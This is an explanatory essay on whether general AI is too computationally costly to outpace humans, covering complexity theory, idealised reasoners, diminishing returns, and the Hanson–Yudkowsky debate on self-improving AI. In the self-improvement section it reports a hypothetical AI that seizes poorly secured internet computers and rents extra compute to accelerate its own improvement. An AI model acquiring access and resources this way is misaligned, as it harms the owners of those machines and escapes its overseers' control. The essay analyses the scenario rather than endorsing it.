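# Is general AI too computationally expensive to outpace humans, and would self-improvement change that?

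## The question, and the costs it turns on

General AI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, including research on AI. Its makers could have it design its successor, have that successor design the next, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and some expect it to take machines far past human ability in a short time. Parts of the process already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of how fast such a process could run, lists AI systems that have found better ways to train neural networks, sped up matrix multiplication, helped write the code of newer systems, and run experiments to improve them.

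One of the older objections to a runaway process of this kind is that general AI, though possible, would need too much compute for anyone to run enough of it to matter. Compute is the amount of computation used or available, which engineers count in operations or in chips of a given kind.

### The argument in premises

Critics have put the objection in several ways, but it comes down to four steps.

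1. General intelligence needs brute force, which means trying a vast number of possibilities with little knowledge to narrow the search.
2. Machine thought therefore costs more than human thought, or else each step up in ability costs many times what the last one cost.
3. Society can supply only so much compute, because chips, electricity and money are all limited.
4. So machines cannot pull ahead of human civilization.

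The second step contains two claims, one about price and one about steepness. The price claim is simpler. In the early 2010s, users of the forum LessWrong debated a page of objections, *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, and one of them estimated the cost of hardware to match a brain. The brain was put at 38 million billion operations per second, and hardware cost $1.80 for each billion operations per second, so the total was a bit under $70 million. Chips at the time managed about two billion operations per second for each watt, so the machine would have drawn some 19 megawatts, compared with a brain's ten watts or so. The commenter concluded that general AI would stay "prohibitively expensive to run". But any argument from price is vulnerable to changes in price, and the commenter conceded in the same thread that better transistors might remove the problem.

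The steepness of the computing requirements is harder to dismiss. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this argument "intelligence fizzle", although he argues for the opposite view. The argument is that for most interesting tasks in computer science, computing power must grow exponentially to produce a linear gain in performance. An AI that does *w* units of work to improve itself then gets back only the logarithm of *w*. With logarithms to base ten, a million units of work return 6, and adding those 6 to the million raises the return only to 6.000003. In Yudkowsky's scenario for this argument, engineers can build a machine with the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann, but it isn't worthwhile because millions of copies would accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and human minds are cheaper.

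The two claims need different answers. A tenfold saving would permanently cut the cost of a $70 million machine to $7 million. The same saving helps much less if costs rise steeply. If each step up costs ten times the last, the saving pays for exactly one more step, and the step after that needs another tenfold saving.

As for the third step, the supply of compute is limited at any moment, but no single developer uses close to all of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A developer with money can therefore grow for a while by taking a larger share. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate.

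### The premise that self-improvement attacks

The argument has a gap between the third step and the fourth. A finite stock of chips limits how much thinking machines can do only if a given piece of thinking keeps needing the same amount of compute. So the argument also needs the premise that software efficiency either stays fixed or improves only as fast as human researchers can improve it.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the standard reply. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" result. Both Ord and Yudkowsky take this passage as their starting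 point.

That passage does not mention cost, but an earlier essay does. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was made and asking it "to design a far more economical and larger machine". He guessed that going from the latent intelligence of a small lizard to that of a human baby would multiply the expense many times, but that going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. He had little to base this on. His cost estimate started from the ten billion neurons of the human cortex, and he said it might be too high because electronic parts would run about a million times as fast as a neuron. He also guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

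"Unquestionably" was too strong in any case. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow even when machines can do the research. New ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the research may have to wait for something that better software can't supply, such as chips or data.

Still, one version of the extra premise, that software efficiency stands still, is plainly false. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute software needs to reach a fixed level of ability, so doubling the efficiency halves the compute. Researchers usually measure it on training. Cunningham and colleagues consider how much training compute it takes to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.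 On unchanged chips, a training run that once took a week would now take about a quarter of an hour. GPT-2's performance is a modest target, and progress on harder abilities may have gone at another rate, but software efficiency has clearly improved. This doesn't rule out the version of the premise in which efficiency improves at the pace of human researchers, which Good's reply contests.

Better software does more with the same chips, so analysts often measure effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with four times as many chips and software three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

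### Training, running and experimenting

"Too expensive" can refer to any of three kinds of compute. A developer uses training compute once, to produce a model. The finished model uses inference compute each time it does some work. Developers use experimental compute to test research ideas before or during the main training run.

A model can be very expensive to train and still cheap to run. During training, a computer processes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The trained model is a file that can be copied without repeating the training, and to answer a question, the computer only has to process the question and the answer. Yudkowsky observes that human expertise can't be copied this way, so every scientist has to spend years in school learning what others already know. Because answering questions takes so much less computation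 than training, the chips used for one training run can afterwards run a great many copies of the model. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, includes this in his definition of "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the hardware used to train such a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. This was a forecast about a future system, based on clusters projected for about 2027. Running costs can also rise, since a model that reasons at length about a hard problem uses far more compute than one that answers at once.

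Experiments are easy to overlook because company accounts tend to include them under training. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, with another $1 billion of research compute spread over several years. Epoch estimated that the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released accounted for only a small part of the total, and concluded that most of the company's compute that year went to experiments. Final runs were also a small share of research spending at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Epoch's explanation for OpenAI's heavy spending is that a company at the frontier has to try many plausible directions to learn which ones work. Experiments' share of spending somewhat overstates their share of computing operations, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

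Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, which it treats as the whole research bill, and $2.7 billion on inference. At both companies, developing models cost more than running them. Anyone who argues that machine thought is too expensive has to say which of these costs they mean. A high training cost matters less when it is spread over more copies of the model, whereas a high inference cost recurs with every hour of work. The cost of experiments may limit how fast machine thought leads to better software, but it does not affect the price of the thought itself.

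### Three thresholds

"Pulling ahead" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that a machine matches one person, that machines match a research workforce, or that they outpace civilization as a whole. These require enormously different amounts of compute.

To match one person, a single copy must do a capable person's work at a price an employer would pay. The $70 million estimate was of this kind. Matching one person would matter a good deal for the labour market, but it would not start a self-improvement loop.

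The self-improvement loop requires AI to do much of the work of the people who improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as automatable once AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Help with a small part of the work produces very little feedback. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this with Google. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their hours searching the web, making search 10% faster saves the company 0.05% of its working time. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. On his illustrative curve, it falls above the level of one human and below that of all humanity.

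By a crude count, outpacing civilization would take by far the most computation of the three. Yudkowsky multiplies seven billion people by a hundred billion neurons each, a thousand synapses per neuron and a hundred firings per second, and gets roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second. The same count gives 10<sup>16</sup> for one person and 10<sup>20</sup> for 10,000 researchers, about 700,000 times less than for humanity. So a society might easily have enough computing power to match its AI researchers, even if it could never match its whole population neuron for neuron.

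Yudkowsky thinks the figure for humanity is far too high a target. Most people are not scientists, scientists sleep and do paperwork, and people can share ideas only slowly, through speech. He cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people who had joined over the internet. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which substantially weakens the example. Because of such inefficiencies, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as civilization effectively applies to the relevant problems. But he doesn't estimate their combined effect, so this remains a suspicion. He also raises a good objection, in the style of the economist Robin Hanson, that AIs might have to spend most of their time doing paid work to support themselves, as people do. The target also rises as cheap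 AI tools help people get more done.

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he puts at 50 million minds for the sake of argument, falls between the last two thresholds. It would be far larger than any research workforce, but equal to less than one per cent of the human population. Whether it could outpace humanity as a whole would depend on how much better and faster each mind was, and on how much of the work had to wait for physical processes.

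### How efficiency becomes labour

The link between software and the size of a machine workforce is a simple identity:

AI labour = compute × efficiency

Ord writes it as *L* = *CA*. Suppose a company's chips can run AI that does the work of 10,000 human researchers. If the software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can do the work of 100,000. The company has gained the equivalent of 90,000 researchers without buying more chips, and it can put all of them to work on the next efficiency gain. Progress that keeps accelerating through software gains alone, with the stock of chips fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion.

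Efficiency in this identity refers to running a model, while the 700-fold figure for GPT-2 refers to training one. The two often improve together, since a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model reduces the computation needed for both. But a method that only shortens training does not change the number of researchers per chip.

The identity counts workers but doesn't measure how intelligent they are. Ord therefore calls this kind of growth an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", to distinguish it from the intelligence explosion that Good described. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. That bound applies to labour, but not necessarily to progress. Ten times as many researchers may not make ten times as many discoveries, and the 100,000 in the example would also have experiments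 to run. The identity includes only the compute that runs the researchers, and the chips they occupy can't be used to test their ideas or train the next model.

There are three competing views. The first is that general intelligence requires exhaustive search and will continue to need too much computation to outpace humans. The second is that an AI could greatly reduce the computation it needs by improving itself. The third is that chips, power and money determine the pace of progress, however much the software improves. These views disagree about what machine work costs now, how fast AI software becomes more efficient, whether each efficiency gain is enough to produce the next, and whether experiments and training runs slow self-improvement.

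## The view that general intelligence needs exhaustive search

Most of the support for this view comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Adams (2026), who worked at Facebook's AI research lab from its beginnings, presents a recent version in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that "intelligence" has no technical definition but "hardness" does, and that hard problems limit any machine just as they limit people. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start.

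The obvious way to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities is to check every route. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips. Twenty allow about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, which would take a computer checking a billion a second nearly two years, and 25 cities would take it almost ten million years. A faster method finds the best way to cover each subset of the cities and builds longer routes from those. It takes roughly *n*² × 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for *n* cities, so the same computer could solve 25 cities in 21 seconds, but 60 cities would still take about 130,000 years. Nobody has found an exact method that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, based on the unproven conjecture P ≠ NP, which holds that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find.

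Delivery companies plan their routes without checking every possible one. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out that people have solved travelling salesman problems of up to 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, or at most 474 metres too long per 1,000 kilometres. Programs find such routes by starting with a reasonable one and rearranging stretches of it whenever that makes it shorter. This is consistent with the theory, because the exponential running time applies to a method that must give the exact answer for every possible map, including the hardest, and real maps are seldom that hard.

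Approximate answers don't work for some problems. A nearly correct key does not open an encrypted message, and Adams suggests using problems like that to confine an AI. Even then, an attacker may be able to avoid the problem. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got around encryption by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs, without solving the underlying mathematics. The argument for exhaustive search therefore depends on whether general intelligence requires the best possible solutions or only good ones.

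### Perfect reasoners

Theorists have worked out what a perfectly general reasoner would do, and it is exhaustive search in the plainest sense. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the weight of a string of bits *x*:

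*M*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>

The sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. A 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program for about a millionth, so simple explanations get most of the weight. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the weight of *x* followed by 1, divided by the weight of *x*.

According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), if a computable process generates the data, the method's total expected squared error stays below a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that process, however long the sequence runs. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends the idea from prediction to action. It considers every program that might describe its surroundings, gives shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

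No computer can run either of them. To calculate *M*(*x*), a computer would have to determine which programs eventually print *x*. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others run forever, and no general procedure can distinguish the two. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its total rises towards the true value, but in general it can't calculate how much is still missing.

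Researchers have designed versions that do run, but these take exponential time. Levin search works on problems whose answers are quick to check. It runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of length ℓ a share 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> of the computing time, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) states that the search takes at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> times as long as the fastest program for the problem, where ℓ is that program's length. If the best program has 20 bits and takes one second, Levin search may take 12 days. If it has 50 bits, about as much as six letters of text, the search may take 36 million years. Hutter wrote in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that this factor "somewhat limits the applicability" of Levin search. He found an algorithm that cuts the factor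 to 5, but it has to search through possible mathematical proofs, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, has the same problem. It considers every program up to a length *l* that runs within a time *t*, and picks the best of those whose estimates of their own performance it can prove. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* gives its computation time per decision as on the order of 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*, plus a set-up time that is also exponential. For programs of just 1,000 bits, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>301</sup>.

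All these exponentials arise because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, and the methods use almost no information about a program in advance except its length. Solomonoff, Levin and Hutter relied on brute force because they wanted the methods to work without any prior knowledge of the world.

So perfect generality is out of reach, but useful generality is not, since people reason about many things without running every program. One line of research tries to do the heavy computation once, during training. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) reports experiments that trained neural networks to predict data generated by universal Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. The results suggest that the networks can learn prediction strategies that apply to a wide range of patterns. A trained network then makes a prediction in one pass, without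 searching through programs.

Such networks don't inherit the guarantee, however. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* calls it an important open problem to extend the theory to imperfectly trained networks, which include all real ones. The ideal agent isn't fully understood either. For simple prediction in a deterministic world, Hutter could prove only that AIXI makes at most about 2<sup>*K*</sup> mistakes, where *K* is the length of the shortest program for that world. That limit is about a million when *K* is 20. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he wrote that he had a strong feeling, "but only weak arguments", that the true number was proportional to *K*. The theory therefore neither guarantees nor rules out that approximations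 needing little compute will work well, and the only way to find out is to build them.

### No free lunch

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, relied on a different theorem, called "no free lunch", in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He stated it as "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, only intelligence specialised for particular problems.

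Three coin flips illustrate the theorem. Suppose all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After two heads, the third flip is heads in one sequence and tails in another, so any rule for guessing it will be right half the time on average. A rule that does better on some sequences does worse on others by the same amount. If the whole world were like this, no method of solving problems would beat blind trial.

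In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky objected that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including the overwhelming majority that have no pattern at all, and that people don't live in one of those. His main example is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is 99.9% after a thousand heads and no tails. Someone who held every sequence equally likely would still say 50%. If the coin turns out to be fair, the rule soon settles close to 50% and does only slightly worse than that person.

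Laplace's rule can't learn that a coin alternates between heads and tails, which a person would notice at once, and a Solomonoff inductor would find patterns that no person could. Yudkowsky uses these examples to rank methods informally from less to more general. He grants that people are specialised in a sense, but points out that they can handle a wide enough range of problems to have walked on the Moon, which octopuses can't. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the no-free-lunch theorem as the trivial statement that nothing beats brute force on random problems, and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

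I think this reply succeeds against Chollet's conclusion, but it leaves the question of cost open.

 

A sequence can have a very short description and still look random to anyone without the key, which is the basis of encryption. For general intelligence to be computationally feasible, the world's patterns must therefore be easy to find as well as simple to describe. The game of Go offers some evidence that they can be. Go has far too many possible games to search exhaustively, yet AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself to play far above human level in three days without learning from human games. However, Go is easier than most problems because it has fixed rules and a clear winner.

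### Diminishing returns

Even without exhaustive search, machines might not get far beyond human level if the computing required rises as steeply as the "intelligence fizzle" argument supposes. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this argument in 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. His evidence came from chess, where Elo points measure a player's strength. A player with a 100-point lead over an opponent should win 64% of their games. From the 1980s on, chess hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially, but the ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line.

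Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time *T* grows like *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly. Under proportional growth, a machine with twice the intelligence improves twice as fast. The table compares the two for a machine that starts at level 10 and gains one unit in the first year.

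| Year | Yearly gain is the base-ten logarithm of the level | Yearly gain is a tenth of the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 22 | 26 |
| 50 | 89 | 1,174 |
| 100 | 196 | 137,806 |

After ten years an observer could hardly tell the two apart, but after a century they differ by a factor of 700. Felten didn't claim to know which describes machine design. He found returns like those in chess "very plausible", and argued that anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why the returns would be better.

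The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, whatever the player's starting rating. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in those odds, and if Felten had plotted the odds, his graph would have curved sharply upward. The graph can't show which measure is right for machine design.

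In posts that Gwern quotes, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine at level 2 could design only a machine at level √2, or 1.41, about 70% of its own level. A 2022 LessWrong essay named the general idea the "hard intelligence hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, raising intelligence is itself a computationally hard problem, so the returns to further effort fall steeply. Gwern replies that Naam's machine could do better than 70% by copying itself. He adds that Naam assumes fixed computing power, while a capable machine could acquire more, although chips and money limit how much.

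Gwern argues more broadly that the argument from complexity needs several premises to hold at once. The tasks that matter must be hard in the worst-case sense, no agent can solve much larger problems than another, slightly better solutions must bring only slightly greater rewards, and small rewards must not add up over time. The salesman problem already counts against the first of these premises. Gwern also quotes Aaronson, who makes a similar point about AI in general, that machines could outdo people without solving arbitrary hard problems if their rules of thumb, though imperfect, were better than the ones evolution gave us.

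Gwern disputes the claim that no agent can get far ahead. He argues that careful code and specialised chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, enough to let it tackle problems twice or ten times as large. Whether the speed-up is enough depends on how steeply the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a thousandfold speed-up allows problems about 32 times as large. If the work doubles with each city added to a route-planning problem, the same speed-up allows ten more cities, and a millionfold speed-up allows twenty. This part of Gwern's reply therefore doesn't help much with problems where the work grows exponentially.

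Gwern's argument that small advantages can bring large rewards is stronger. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. The gap implies that Komodo would win about 94% of single games, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches (ignoring draws). An investor with an edge of one percentage point a year can also become very rich. Gwern finds diminishing returns in animal brains too. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem 11 times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Diminishing returns to neurons did not stop humans from taking over the planet. The comparison is loose, since human dominance also owes much to culture and numbers, but it shows that poor returns on one measure can go with enormous consequences on another.

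Gwern also quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics "need never fear for lack of work". Gwern notes that chess and Go are computationally hard in much the same way, and that machines had already won at both. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are further evidence against Myhrvold's prediction.

### A claimed proof of intractability

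The arguments so far rest on analogies between intelligence and other hard problems. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating a human-like or human-level mind by machine learning is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but would take an astronomical amount of time and data in any realistic case.

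The argument uses an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as needed, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer may use any learning method, present or future, and knows that some program would do the job and fit in the available memory. That program may even be quick to run. The theorem therefore concerns the computation needed to find the program, which corresponds to training compute, and not the computation needed to run it.

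The standard of success is also very low. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in some situation. Picking at random would succeed 1% of the time, and the engineer's program only has to beat that by a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, as long as it stays above 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe the situation and *d* is fixed. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success stays above a similar limit. According to the paper's "Ingenia Theorem", no method can meet even this standard in a time that grows only as a power of *n*.

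The proof works by contradiction, using an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and a promise that either a small, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as the salesman problem in the relevant sense. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the examples several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if not, none does. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible on standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

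Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it seems. They expect careful tests to expose each one as a decoy.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. He explains that the argument begins with examples of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any examples that a computer could generate efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on the arbitrary patterns that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The proof therefore shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

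To show that the proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. Every step still holds, so learning to label the images should also be intractable, but neural networks have labelled them successfully since 2012. The same kind of substitution would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mistake resembles arguing that nobody can plan a delivery route because the travelling salesman problem is hard in the worst case.

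Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what people see follows the regularities of natural scenes. Learning methods also have built-in biases that suit some kinds of structure, as did the networks that succeeded on ImageNet. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains patterns no such method could learn. People carrying out arbitrary algorithms with pen and paper might seem to provide such patterns, but these may be easy to learn if the examples include the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem fails to rule out human-level AI, not that human-level AI is achievable. His criticism has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof.

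Even a repaired proof would have limited bearing on runaway AI, because it would concern programs that behave like people. A machine could be much better than people at chess or chip design while behaving nothing like them.

### Evolution as a search

Natural selection produced human-level intelligence by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years. If engineers had to repeat that search, they would need an immense amount of computation. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this idea in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her "evolution anchor" assumes that training such a system would take as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed together. This was the highest of several anchors she considered, and it far exceeds the computation used in any training run to date.

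Engineers will probably need less search than natural selection did. Natural selection can reach a design only through a series of small changes, each of which has to produce an organism that survives. Yudkowsky notes in his reply to Chollet that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, yet engineers build skyscrapers and cars. Selection also favored intelligence only where it helped animals survive and reproduce. Engineers can test for ability directly and discard a poor design without waiting for a generation to pass.

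Guerzhoy (2026) raises a more basic difficulty for the view that producing intelligence is intractable, which is that evolution is a physical process and it produced people. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* argues that if no physical process can tractably produce human-level language, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. But intractability describes how fast the required computation grows with problem size, and a single problem of fixed size can still be solved with enough computation. Evolution may have solved it this way, using a very large amount of computation that Cotra's anchor is meant to estimate.

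That estimate could be too low if evolution was unusually lucky on Earth. Intelligent observers exist only on planets where evolution produced them, so the search that led to humans may have been much shorter than a typical one. The estimate also counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, which an engineer repeating evolution might have to do. Neither problem matters much to engineers who start from what is already known about brains, learning and language, because they have far less to search for. Despite the computation evolution needed to produce it, the human brain runs on very little power.

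## The view that a machine could make itself far cheaper

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so machine intelligence might also become very cheap to run. Those who expect runaway self-improvement add that a machine capable of AI research could find some of the savings itself by working on its own software. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a second debate in 2011. "Foom" is slang for an AI going from modest abilities to abilities far beyond anyone else's within weeks or even hours.

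### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the typical scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). A small team builds a system that needs very little compute, a "brain in a box in a basement", and the system improves itself until it is vastly more capable than people. This requires the first version to use its compute inefficiently enough to leave a lot of room for improvement. Yudkowsky thought it would. In the scenario he feared most, programmers who don't really understand intelligence find tricks that work, and build a mind that thinks less well than they do but much faster.

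J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher who doubted that self-improvement would be quick, likewise predicted in *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) that the first programs would be incomplete and full of bugs. He thought that mature, highly optimised software running at 10 to 100 trillion operations per second might match a person, but that early versions would not.

The AI could then edit itself, which people can't do. Suppose its makers give it the ordinary programming problem of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. Because the AI's own memory uses the old method, it could install the new one and work on the next problem with a better memory. It could also copy part of itself, run controlled experiments on the copy, and keep whichever version works best. In Yudkowsky's view, human inventions such as science are different because they changed what people know but not how their brains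 work.

He also expected the AI to find a large surplus of hardware. In one of his examples, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It takes over poorly secured computers on the internet, or does paid work with only half its computing power and rents more with the earnings. If it gets 10,000 times as much computing power but uses it so poorly that it improves only ten times as fast, the fifty years shrink to five. Any later gain in efficiency then applies to ten million processors instead of a thousand.

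A surplus that large was easier to imagine in 2008, when AI projects were small. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share implies that if the company had taken over all the world's other AI compute at the end of 2025, it would have had only seven to ten times as much as before. A single AI inside the company would start with less compute, so it could gain proportionally more. But the biggest surplus may now come from more efficient software, because any reduction in the compute it needs immediately frees some of the developer's own chips.

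One reader of Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* objected that the code of a working AI would probably be fairly small and already well optimised by people. The AI's mind would consist of a vast number of learned values, which it might not be able to reorganise. This fairly describes today's language models, which can't rewrite their own reasoning the way a programmer rewrites a slow program. Another reader replied that building a new AI and improving oneself are much the same thing for an AI. That is true, and a model could design a better training method for its successor, but training the successor would still cost money.

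### Hanson's reply

Hanson argued that big improvements seldom come from a few general insights. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

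He thought the same was true of minds, which he compared to cities. New York works well because people have got many details right, and nobody fully understands how they fit together. A planner with a brilliant theory of cities could not build a better one in the desert and expect everyone to move there. A mind also has many parts that depend on one another, so Hanson expected minds to improve gradually, through changes to separate parts.

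Yudkowsky answered by pointing to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have nearly the same brain areas, and the five million years since they separated left little time for complicated new machinery to evolve, but only humans do science. He guessed in 2011 that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a general AI, and probably not as many as a hundred. Hanson granted that something important had changed in humans, but he suspected it was the ability to share culture, and he saw no reason to expect a series of further changes that large.

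Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson predicted language models very well. The models use a general learning method, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design, but much of their ability comes from a huge amount of human writing, as Hanson might have expected given his view that a mind's power comes mainly from what it contains. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and Yudkowsky was right that it would not lead to general AI.

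Hanson's reply concerns how suddenly the efficiency gains would come and whether one project could keep them to itself. It doesn't show that the total gain would be small. A thousand separate 1% improvements would together make software about 21,000 times as efficient. Hanson also didn't deny that small hardware could be very powerful. In 2011, an audience member asked him about a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future. Hanson had no doubt that it could let its owner take over the world. When Yudkowsky held up a phone and asked whether something that size would do, Hanson said it probably would.

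### How much computation a brain does

One way to estimate how little computation machine thought could need is to count the brain's operations. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used several methods to do this in a 2020 report. Byrnes builds on one of them in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023).

The method counts signals between brain cells. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. Carlsmith's figures were as follows:

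1. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
2. Each carries 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, which makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second.
3. A computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal.

Multiplying these gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Yudkowsky's crude count for one person, 10<sup>16</sup>, is near the top of this range because he assumed neurons fire a hundred times a second.

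Byrnes thinks Carlsmith was too cautious. He assumes at most 10<sup>14</sup> signals per second and one operation per signal, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. He considers even this too high, because imitating a machine part by part is wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He also cites the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer needed a 3,000-megahertz PC to imitate it perfectly, but imitations good enough for playing the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would reduce his estimate by a further factor of about 100 for software that uses the brain's methods without simulating its cells, though he admits he offers no justification for the number.

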